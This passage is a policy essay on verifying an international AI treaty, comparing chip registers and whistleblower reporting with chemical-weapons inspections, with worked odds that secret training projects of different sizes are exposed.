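AI's clearest advantage over chemicals is that advanced chips are easier to track. Few companies can make them, and each chip can have its own serial number, whereas companies all over the world make chemicals that weapons programmes can use. Inspectors could check factory output against the chip register for gaps, as they compare countries' chemical exports and imports. Mismatches should be less common than the 70 percent found in the larger chemical shipments, but only if governments keep the records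 carefully. The register would also miss chips sold before it existed and any that a country made secretly.

A large AI project is therefore harder to equip in secret than a chemical one. A small project could use old or smuggled chips, and only a nearly complete register would reveal it.

Whistleblowers could reveal what physical evidence does not, especially the purpose of a training run. If each person who knew about a secret run had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 staff would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year, and a project with 20 staff would have an 18 percent chance.

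Whether insiders will report cheating depends more on the country than on the technology. An engineer at a private company can change jobs, hire a lawyer and talk to a regulator, and a treaty could offer rewards and asylum. Syria's weapons experts described the secret programme to OPCW teams after the government they had worked for fell. A large AI project may be harder to keep secret than a small chemical workshop because it may employ more people, but a state that can frighten chemists into silence can also frighten programmers.
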